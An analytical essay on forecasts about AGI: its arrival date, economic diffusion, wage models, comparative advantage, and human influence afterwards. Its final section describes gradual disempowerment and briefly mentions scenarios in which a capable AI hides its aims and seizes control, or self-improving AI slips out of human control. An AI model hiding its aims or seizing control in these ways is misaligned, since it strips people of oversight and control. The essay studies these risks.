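Narayanan has since been more explicit about what could break the pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine-learning conference in July that his framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note that September, he predicted that AI could take over every task people know how to specify without causing a sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks.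 A closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people is different, he wrote, because people could lose control of it. He thinks regulating that loop would be better than regulating superintelligence or limiting computing power.

So Narayanan does recognise a milestone that people should act on, but it isn't AGI. This is less of a reversal than it may appear, since the May 2025 essay already called for early warning of self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards this milestone. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The three also want to remove some of the obstacles to diffusion. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they would look for ways to speed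 up the trials. Governments and firms therefore have some control over how long diffusion takes.

### Forty years from the power station to the factory

The best-known evidence for slow diffusion comes from electricity. The light bulb dates from 1879 and the first central power stations from 1881. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920, and the large gains in productivity began only then.

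The delay had a lot to do with how factories were laid out. History News Network describes how one huge steam engine drove a whole factory through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around the engine. Replacing the engine with a big electric motor did not change that layout. The greater benefit came from giving each machine its own motor, because machines could then stand wherever the work required. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this shift from 1880 to 1930. Rinehart (2026) applied this history to AI in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. Electricity made a new kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers who were willing to redesign. The 30% gain in software releases may be what a firm gets from adopting AI without reorganizing its work.

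In *Computer and Dynamo*, David used the same history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, which suggests the comparison was a good one.

The later history of electrification fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a "marked acceleration" in American manufacturing after the First World War and calls it a discontinuity. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 main branches of industry. There was no sudden advance in motors in 1919, so the history supports the claim that sudden effects don't require one. But it also shows that decades of slow diffusion can end in rapid change across almost a whole sector, so a 1910 forecast that electricity would only ever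 bring gradual improvement would have been wrong within fifteen years.

### A revolution without a first day

The Industrial Revolution is even harder to date. T. S. Ashton's history covers 1760 to 1830, while the economist Walt Rostow placed Britain's "take-off" between 1783 and 1802. People living at the time could not have known which dates historians would choose, and later estimates make any choice look arbitrary, because they put growth in British output per person well below 1% a year until about 1830.

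But Britain was very different before and after the Industrial Revolution. Farming was the largest occupation in 1700, and by 1900 it employed only about one worker in ten. The year 1900 falls after the revolution on both Ashton's dates and Rostow's. As with nightfall, the lack of an exact start matters only for questions that depend on one.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the Industrial Revolution to explain why they do not forecast further ahead. When it began, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. *AI as Normal Technology*, the paper on which all their later essays build, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. A technology can therefore be normal in their sense and still leave people living in a different world.

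Other technologies have advanced in sudden jumps. AI Impacts examined nearly 40 technological trends and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's usual progress at once. The group looked partly at cases where people already suspected a jump, so the count does not show how common jumps are in general.

The ten also had very different consequences. One was the *Great Eastern*, a ship of 1858 so large that it was centuries ahead of the trend in ship size. It failed commercially as a passenger liner, and ordinary shipping changed little. Another was the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866, which the same ship laid. News that had taken more than a week to cross the ocean by steamer now took minutes, and traders in London and New York could use it at once. The cable worked with existing markets, newspapers and land telegraphs, so little else had to change first.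 AI that fits into existing systems, such as an agent that operates ordinary software, may likewise spread faster than the electric motor did.

### The American economy in 2026

AI's largest visible effect on the American economy so far comes from building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. That is about 1.3% of GDP above the earlier trend, but about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which do not add to American output. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, ran these numbers through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The true effect may be larger because,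 as Furman warns in *What If?*, this model tends to produce small responses.

Furman leaves out any benefit from using AI, so these figures would be much the same if the finished data centres stood idle. That benefit should appear in productivity, where he thinks there are signs of a small gain but calls them "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Furman's guess from July that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

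In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. The argument relies on a "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms learn to use it and raises it later. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. It also finds that AI's effects on the labour market are small and mixed, though young workers may be an exception.

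Adoption, by contrast, has been fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has already passed what superforecasters expected for the end of 2026. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that people confuse access with diffusion. After ChatGPT's fast start, its second 100 million users apparently took about a year to arrive. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included dictation, and the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12%. These are good reasons to distrust user counts. They apply less to revenue, because a firm that pays by the amount of text processed is presumably using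 the product. But a firm can spend heavily on AI before finding a way to work better.

The small effect on productivity does not help much in choosing between the two views. ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026, and nobody could have found electricity in the productivity statistics in 1885, four years after the first power stations. *AI 2027* also agreed, in the joint statement, that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI existed. Both sides therefore predicted roughly what Furman found.

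His forecast also shows that a change can have large effects even if economists never agree on when it began. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. That would cut the time it takes output per hour to double from 47 years to 28. After thirty years, workers would produce about a third more per hour than they would have on the old trend.

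### Saying which change one means

Helen Toner wants people to drop the word "AGI" for a different reason. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but has no clear edge from inside. She thinks today's AI systems are already inside the cloud, so the word no longer refers to anything specific.

She finds that people use the term "AGI" mainly to make one of two predictions: that AI still has a long way to go, or that something will change in kind. For the first, she suggests describing AI that is far more capable than today's. For the second, she asks speakers to name the change and its cause. If they fear permanent mass unemployment, they should talk about AI that adapts to new work as well as people do. If they think people will owe something to AI, they should talk about AI that is conscious or has moral status. These events could happen years apart and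 would call for different responses, such as unemployment insurance or legal protection for machines. Some of her replacements are vague too, and researchers may disagree about whether an AI is conscious even more than about whether it is AGI, but they would at least be disagreeing about the thing that matters to them.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) make a political case against the term. They argue that company leaders use promises of AGI to attract public money and avoid accountability, and they advise readers to ask which social problems a speaker is trying to cover up. That is a sensible question to ask anyone raising money, but it doesn't affect whether AGI's arrival can be dated, because a company could exploit a precisely defined milestone just as easily.

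### Losing the date and keeping the "after"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries, as computers and the iPhone had. If he is right, nobody will be able to date AGI's arrival from GDP data.

Steady growth would not rule out an "after". An economy that grows at a constant 2% a year for 250 years ends up about 140 times as large. Karpathy's period also begins around the time of the Industrial Revolution, when growth became much faster, and he does not expect to see that kind of change again. The old trend may also be a poor guide because earlier inventions made workers more productive, whereas AGI could do the work itself.

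The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that a destination can be clear from afar and become vague on approach. A driver can be sure that there are mountains fifty miles ahead, and she has no reason to doubt it when she reaches the foothills and cannot say where the mountains begin. Toner's cloud is a similar image, although she concludes that travellers already inside it need better directions. If Irving is right, disputes over the definition of AGI do not show that there is no such thing. His argument does not prove that AGI exists as a destination, however, because something that looks clear from a distance may not be there.

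Uneven abilities, conflicting definitions and slow diffusion are strong reasons to doubt that AGI will have a single arrival date. They are no reason to doubt that there will be a post-AGI world, since the Industrial Revolution had the same features and a different world still followed it. Anyone who rejects the idea of a post-AGI world would have to show that the changes never add up to a difference in kind, or that they never settle into a describable state.

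Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the first in their essay on software engineers. They argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every firm can use it to decide equally well, so the valuable human decisions shift to harder ones. They see no limit to this process. If it continued indefinitely, people would keep the same kind of role however good AI became. The evidence so far comes from a few years in which people were still better than AI at deciding what to build, so it cannot show what would happen if they were not. Even in the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks and leave people to control AI systems and decide how to use them. A society where most people did that work would already be very different from today's.

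The second possibility, that change never settles, is harder to rule out. If AI reorganised work and government every ten years, "the post-AGI world" would refer to a long series of different worlds, and a forecast about one might be useless for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict that far ahead.

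## Forecasts of human work after AGI

Some economists assume that AGI arrives, without predicting when, and model what people would earn afterwards. Their models differ more on wages than on whether people would have work.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into small, unchanging tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises steadily. The economy needs the whole range of tasks, so extra work on one is a poor substitute for missing work on another.

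An extreme version of the model, in which no task can replace another, shows how wages behave. In it, an economy has 100 workers and 900 machines, and each unit of output takes one hour of work spread evenly over all the tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per hour | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 80% | 500 | 5 |
| 89% | 909 | 9.1 |
| 91% | 1,000 | 1 |
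| 100% | 1,000 | 1 |

If machines make up 90% of the combined workforce, the turning point comes when they can do 90% of the tasks. When they can do only 89%, some machines stand idle because there aren't enough people to do the other 11%, so employers compete for every worker. When they can do 91%, workers have time left after finishing the tasks only people can do. They spend it on work that machines also do, where one more worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine.

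In Korinek and Suh's own example, with ten machines for every worker and tasks that can replace each other a little, the fall in wages is less abrupt. Wages rise until machines can do slightly more than 80% of the tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%. The technology improves smoothly throughout, and wages collapse before AGI arrives, which they define as AI that can perform every task people can.

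Investment can postpone the collapse. With 9,900 machines instead of 900, workers would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of the tasks. Wages therefore depend on how quickly machines are built compared with how quickly tasks are automated. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative values, long-run wages grow about twice as fast as the remaining human tasks disappear, if no more than 9% disappear each year. Above that rate, investment starts to fall behind and wage growth slows, and above 18% a year wages collapse.

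They simulate four futures. If there are always harder tasks left and machines take over 1% of the remainder each year, output and wages both grow at roughly 2%, much as they have for a century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse while growth climbs to 18% a year. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In the last simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year. The periods of five and 20 years are inputs to the model, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that they come from a guess about AGI by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

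The model's weak point is that nobody can measure how many difficult tasks remain or determine whether there is a hardest one. Korinek and Suh argue that difficulty has an upper limit because the human brain has finite computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human decisions to keep moving to harder problems, which in effect assumes there is no limit. The model shows what follows from each belief but gives no reason to prefer either.

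Two extensions of the model also give opposite results. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research, wages eventually grow explosively along with output. When they instead add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, labor stops being scarce within 25 years, even if machines can never do some tasks. They did not combine the two extensions, so the long-run direction of wages in the model remains open.

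A government could also ban machines from doing certain work. Korinek and Suh calculate that this would keep wages growing, but that the economy would lose a little output at first and eventually almost everything it could have produced.

### Pay tied to the price of computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with some finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

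Restrepo then separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts, the work of judges and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

The number of people in the model is fixed, so any bottleneck work left entirely to them would hold back everything else. The price of that work would rise until it became profitable to use computers, so computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. After that, a worker's contribution is the computing power she frees for other uses. If imitating an accountant for an hour takes computing power that rents for $30, the accountant can earn $30 an hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise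 they would be replaced.

Pay then stops rising with economic growth. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing power. If computers supply 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If computers supply 900 units, workers receive 10%, and if they supply 9,900, workers receive 1%. Each worker's pay is the same in all three cases, but the owners of computers become far richer.

Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. The computers together would therefore match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Their computing power would have to grow enormously to exceed that of eight billion people, unless programs can do most jobs with much less than a brain uses.

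Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot lower workers' total pay below its level before AGI, because a representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. They would stay in the AGI economy only if they could earn at least that much there.

This result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, because in both models pay can fall to what workers could produce without the machines, but no lower. In the table, pay falls from 9.1 to 1, which is also what workers earned when machines could do nothing. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power, while people today already earn more because of the machines they work with.

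Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that even if full automation is a gain over no automation, it may not be a gain over today's partial automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The zone without AGI would also have to outbid the AGI economy for land and minerals. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails in that case, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. One of two hosts who discussed Restrepo's paper on the podcast Empiricrafting raised his estimate of the chance of higher real wages a century after AGI from 70% to 71% after the discussion.

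Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year around the turn of the century, but by only 8% a year by 2013. They estimate that even if the cost of computer vision halves every year, people will remain cheaper for decades at some jobs it can already do. They also cite AI's low score on the second ARC-AGI test as a sign that some abilities might need vast computing power, but that score is already out of date.

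Whether pay falls suddenly depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate a job only when it becomes worthwhile, and pay adjusts gradually. If the limit is a lack of suitable programs, an occupation can lose much of its pay on the day somebody writes one that works. Pay would then fall at a different time in each occupation, and a nurse or an electrician could learn very little about their own prospects from a single date for AGI.

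### What comparative advantage guarantees

Neither model predicts that people will be unable to find work, even if AI is better at everything. The reason is comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to whoever gives up the least by doing it. Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example. An AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in an appointment and a human doctor provides $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 of value in engineering, so it is better used there, and the human doctor keeps the job despite being worse at it.

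The principle does not predict how well the job pays. Suppose an AI system provides 20 units of care an hour and a person provides 4, and families do not mind which they get. If an hour of the AI costs $100, a unit of its care costs $5, so the person can charge at most $20 an hour. If the AI's price falls to $10 an hour, a unit costs 50 cents, and the person still has work but can charge at most $2 an hour.

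Smith expects computing power to stay expensive because a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for it. Some evidence supports this. In a June 2026 interview, Patel pointed out that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since.

Even a fall in pay to $2 an hour would be harmless if all prices fell by the same proportion. The care worker's hourly pay buys four units of care at either price. But she would struggle to afford rent, food and heating, because cheaper AI does not by itself make land and energy cheaper. Both may become more expensive if AI's owners want more of them for data centres.

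This happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things after cars appeared, but the land and human effort they needed had become worth more elsewhere. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that people now keep far fewer horses, mostly for entertainment. Smith takes the comparison seriously enough to favour legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may use.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that new inventions may keep wages up for many years, but that invention must eventually reach physical limits while land stays scarce. The essay puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These are one economist's guesses, and they concern only wages, so people could still live well on dividends, public benefits or charity.

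### Work that people want people to do

Many families would mind whether a person or an AI provides care, although the care example assumed they would not. When they do mind, the price of AI no longer caps what a person can earn. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, calls such work the "relational sector" and thinks it could be large. It includes singers and athletes, but also doctors who rely on AI for paperwork and diagnoses and explain the results to patients in person.

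In one of his experiments, Imas told Patel, participants bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI print did not change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with one artist, which is hard to provide in bulk.

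MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), the opening of an essay by Imas, describes a larger case. Starbucks spent years automating its coffee shops, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop. This is only one company with a particular product, and its customers were choosing between people and today's machines. Restrepo doubts that a preference for people would survive much better machines. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked "the human touch".

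Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, raised another doubt in the same interview. He imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 who was told that machines would one day provide all the transport and yogurt anyone could want. The economist might have concluded that people would spend the rest of their money on singers. But inventors came up with thousands of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same to happen again.

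If machines make everything else, labour's share of income is roughly the share that people spend on human work. That share could shrink without making workers poorer. If income rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, total pay still rises by two thirds. Imas's optimism and Trammell's doubt both depend on how much people would pay to keep a person involved in the work. Imas stresses that economists have hardly any data on this for most kinds of work.

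### What economists forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median economist's forecast for the United States in 2050 | Overall | If progress is rapid |
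|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | | 80% |

In a survey-based forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%. The institute attributes about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, with an ageing population among the other causes.

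These numbers are very far from the 18% growth and collapsing wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations. The economists' reasons included slow diffusion, shortages of chips and power, and the lack of any precedent for such growth in a rich country. They were also forecasting the effects of AI that does most tasks, not all of them. "Most tasks" could mean 80% or 91%, and in the table above workers earn 5 at 80% but only 1 at 91%. A moderate forecast for AI that does most tasks is therefore compatible with a drastic one for AI that does all of them.

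The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario, with an 80% range for growth in 2050 from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would improve, so better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would not resolve most of the disagreement.

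When asked what governments should do, 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if machines take over some occupations but not others. It would help little in the world Restrepo describes, where every skill is worth only the computing power it saves.

### Young workers in 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, of Stanford University, have produced the best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment. In 2025 they found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they estimated that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers, but they found no widespread displacement across the workforce.

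Evidence from other countries offers partial support. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study in which young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, but the fall was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

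Taken together, the studies make it likely that some employers are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but unlikely that AI has yet reduced total employment. The studies are weak evidence about life after AGI. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for most of the way to full automation and then collapse, so we would expect healthy wages in 2026 whether or not a collapse is coming.

### Chess and Go

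Chess gives a longer record of what people do after machines overtake them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer, and for some years a person and a program together played better than either alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers.

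This advantage probably disappeared in the 2010s, as programs became so strong that overruling them was usually a mistake. The exact year is unknown, partly because few such tournaments took place. People thus remained useful in chess for perhaps 15 years after a program beat the best human player.

Chess itself flourished, and by the end of 2022 Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members. Players want an opponent of about their own strength, and spectators want to see how a person copes with pressure, which a program does not feel. Programs also help amateurs check their games and get some idea of who is winning a championship match.

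In Go the change was more abrupt. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. Professionals then studied the machines' moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that their decisions became better and more original after AlphaGo. But Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat. Being the best had been part of his reason for playing, and that was no longer possible.

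### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians have more to lose than chess players, because their work is to discover things nobody knows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The partnership resembles the chess teams of 2005, except that the person led at the start and fell behind during a single project.

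The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish it. A version of 76,000 lines followed within five days. Other mathematicians have also worked on making machine proofs easier to understand. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that two long-standing assumptions in computer science were false. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they had simplified and strengthened it.

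AI may soon be better than mathematicians at simplifying proofs too. But a mathematician who wants to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true cannot have a machine do the understanding for her, so she still has a reason to do mathematics even if nobody needs her to discover anything.

### Purpose without being needed

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how much human activity would remain in a "solved world", where technology can do everything people now do for a practical reason. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs and turn to leisure, from deep redundancy, in which much of leisure loses its point as well. People would have less reason to exercise if a pill made them fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge straight into their heads.

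Bostrom thinks a good life would still be possible. People could enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as climbers do when they refuse a helicopter. Some purposes depend on a particular person. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer cannot replace him.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects years of unusually intense work before people have more leisure, and no mass unemployment. He told an audience at Google DeepMind that people will be "drenched in meaning" because they will have to rebuild every institution, from charities to governments. He expects many new jobs in gathering data for AI, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adapt AI to their own ways.

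Cowen regards AI progress as a continuum and forecasts a long transition in which slow human institutions keep people busy and useful. He says much less about the period afterward, when he imagines people picking up a flute or petting a sheep. His forecast could be right for everyone now alive without answering Bostrom's question.

Restrepo thinks people would suffer a real loss, because work has given them the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in his model of the AGI economy hardly anyone would notice.

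Chess offers only limited reassurance on this point because it differs from an economy in important ways. Tournaments ban computers, which makes each one a small version of Restrepo's zone without AGI. Spectators don't mind the ban because they came to watch humans compete. But a hospital that banned AI would lose patients to one that used it.

Very few chess players earn a living from the game. The rest pay for it through other work, and most are needed at their jobs and by their families. Their example shows that people can enjoy one activity in which they are not needed. No society has yet tried to live with only such activities, or had to decide who would pay for them.

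## Forecasts of human influence after AGI

If most people stopped working, somebody would have to decide how to support them. Economists who model wages after AGI mostly assume that people would decide this, through governments and property law. Some AI researchers doubt that assumption, and they disagree about whether anyone could say when people lost that power.

### Losing influence without a takeover

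*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes humans losing influence more slowly than in older accounts of AI catastrophe, where a very capable system hides its aims and then seizes control. In the slower process, no AI has to be hostile and nobody has to plan anything. Sam Altman voiced a similar worry at a Federal Reserve event, where he described a society that relies on AI systems it cannot understand and drifts in "a sort of strange direction" without malice from anyone (Washington Times, 2025).

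Kulveit and colleagues begin by giving two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, so companies have to pay workers, and governments have to keep taxpayers and soldiers reasonably content. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

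AI could remove companies' need for human workers. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. But most people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages, since companies make what customers can pay for. If labour's share of income shrinks as far as some economists' models allow, companies could earn more by supplying data centres than by supplying households.

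Governments need people to pay taxes and to use force on their behalf. Suppose taxes on wages bring in 60% of a government's revenue. A general strike then costs the government 60% of its revenue while it lasts. If wage taxes later bring in only 3%, and taxes on AI companies most of the rest, the same strike costs 3% and the government can wait it out. Soldiers also have power over their rulers because they can refuse orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused an order that an automated force would probably have obeyed, to storm the parliament building.

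Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Until now, an idea could spread only if people adopted it and passed it on, which limited how much it could harm them. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. If AI systems write most of what people read, and learn from one another's writing, ideas can spread whether or not they benefit the people who believe them.

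Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as apps that keep users awake at night. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue such rewards more effectively than people do.

Each loss also makes the others worse. People usually use one system to correct another, for example by electing a government to restrain companies. But companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying, a government that depends on those companies for tax revenue would have reason to listen, and AI-written news could make the arrangement seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that people might eventually be unable to get even the resources they need to live.

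The early steps of this argument are more convincing than the last one. Strikes and mutinies have won concessions, so people would probably lose something if they could no longer threaten either. The conclusion that people would go hungry requires several more assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their power. That progress depends on investors, power stations and political consent, and a society in which millions were losing their livelihoods might well interrupt it.

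### Whether voters, owners or aligned AI could keep people in charge

People could still keep control by law even if nobody needed their labour. Retired people are some evidence for this. Governments do not need their work but still pay them pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. But workers support pensions partly because the money goes to their own parents and they expect to retire themselves. After AGI there might be no powerful group with a similar stake in everyone else's welfare.

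Oil states are a closer comparison, since they too can fund themselves with little labour from their citizens. Several are autocracies that buy off discontent or suppress it. Norway was a stable democracy long before it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. A single country is weak evidence, but it suggests that people are more likely to keep their influence if they secure it before their government stops needing their taxes.

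In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that could slow AI development. It would be representative of humanity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would need a way to make companies and governments obey, which would probably be easier to find today than after the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

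People might also keep control as owners. Shareholders in AI companies would still have income and votes, as long as courts enforced their property rights. But owners who spend on themselves fall behind owners who reinvest everything. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One reinvests all her returns, while the other spends a quarter of hers, so her fortune grows by 15% a year. After thirty years, the second investor's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 22%. She is also 66 times as rich as when she started, so an owner can lose influence without hardship.

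Most people own far too little for this to help them and would depend on redistribution. Paying everyone in the world $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. A much larger economy could easily afford that, but people would have to secure the money from governments and companies that had little need of them.

Alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, would not be enough by itself either, according to Kulveit and colleagues. An obedient AI does what its operator tells it to do, and a company will still use it to replace staff if competitors are replacing theirs. Aligned AI could still help a great deal, for example by showing voters a policy's likely effects, or by negotiating agreements between competitors who would all prefer to slow down. Much depends on whether ordinary people get this help as early as companies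 and governments do.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that AGI does not hold out the promise of a bureaucracy without humans. If they are right, governments would still need officials, and those officials could still refuse orders.

### The workshops on post-AGI equilibria

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped organise a workshop on these questions in July 2025. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, its announcement, asked what people would still do once AGI had changed the world, and which positive equilibria, "if any", are stable. An equilibrium here is a way of running society that nobody with the power to change it has a reason to abandon.

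Joe Carlsmith asked in the opening talk whether anyone can compete with "locusts", agents that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. This is an extreme form of the two investors' problem. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued from history that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research group, answered with a model from evolutionary game theory. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell's model has equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. A world dominated by the United States and China might come close to meeting that condition, although companies compete too.

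Duvenaud concluded in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a post-AGI world in which human interests are still respected. He did not think doom was obvious, but the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

A second workshop, in San Diego that December, also produced no good answer, though participants had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the question. The organisers planned a third for May 2026, which would partly cover how political systems could adapt once people are no longer necessary.

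The workshops are better evidence of how little work exists on the subject than of how the future will go. Some of the organisers had already published the pessimistic case, and most talks at the first workshop lasted less than ten minutes. A few dozen people could not describe a stable and pleasant outcome in a day, but one might still exist.

### The point of no return

Gradual disempowerment has no obvious date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that does not come from one agent causing "a single defining event". But if the loss becomes irreversible, there must have been a last time when people could have reversed it, even if nobody noticed.

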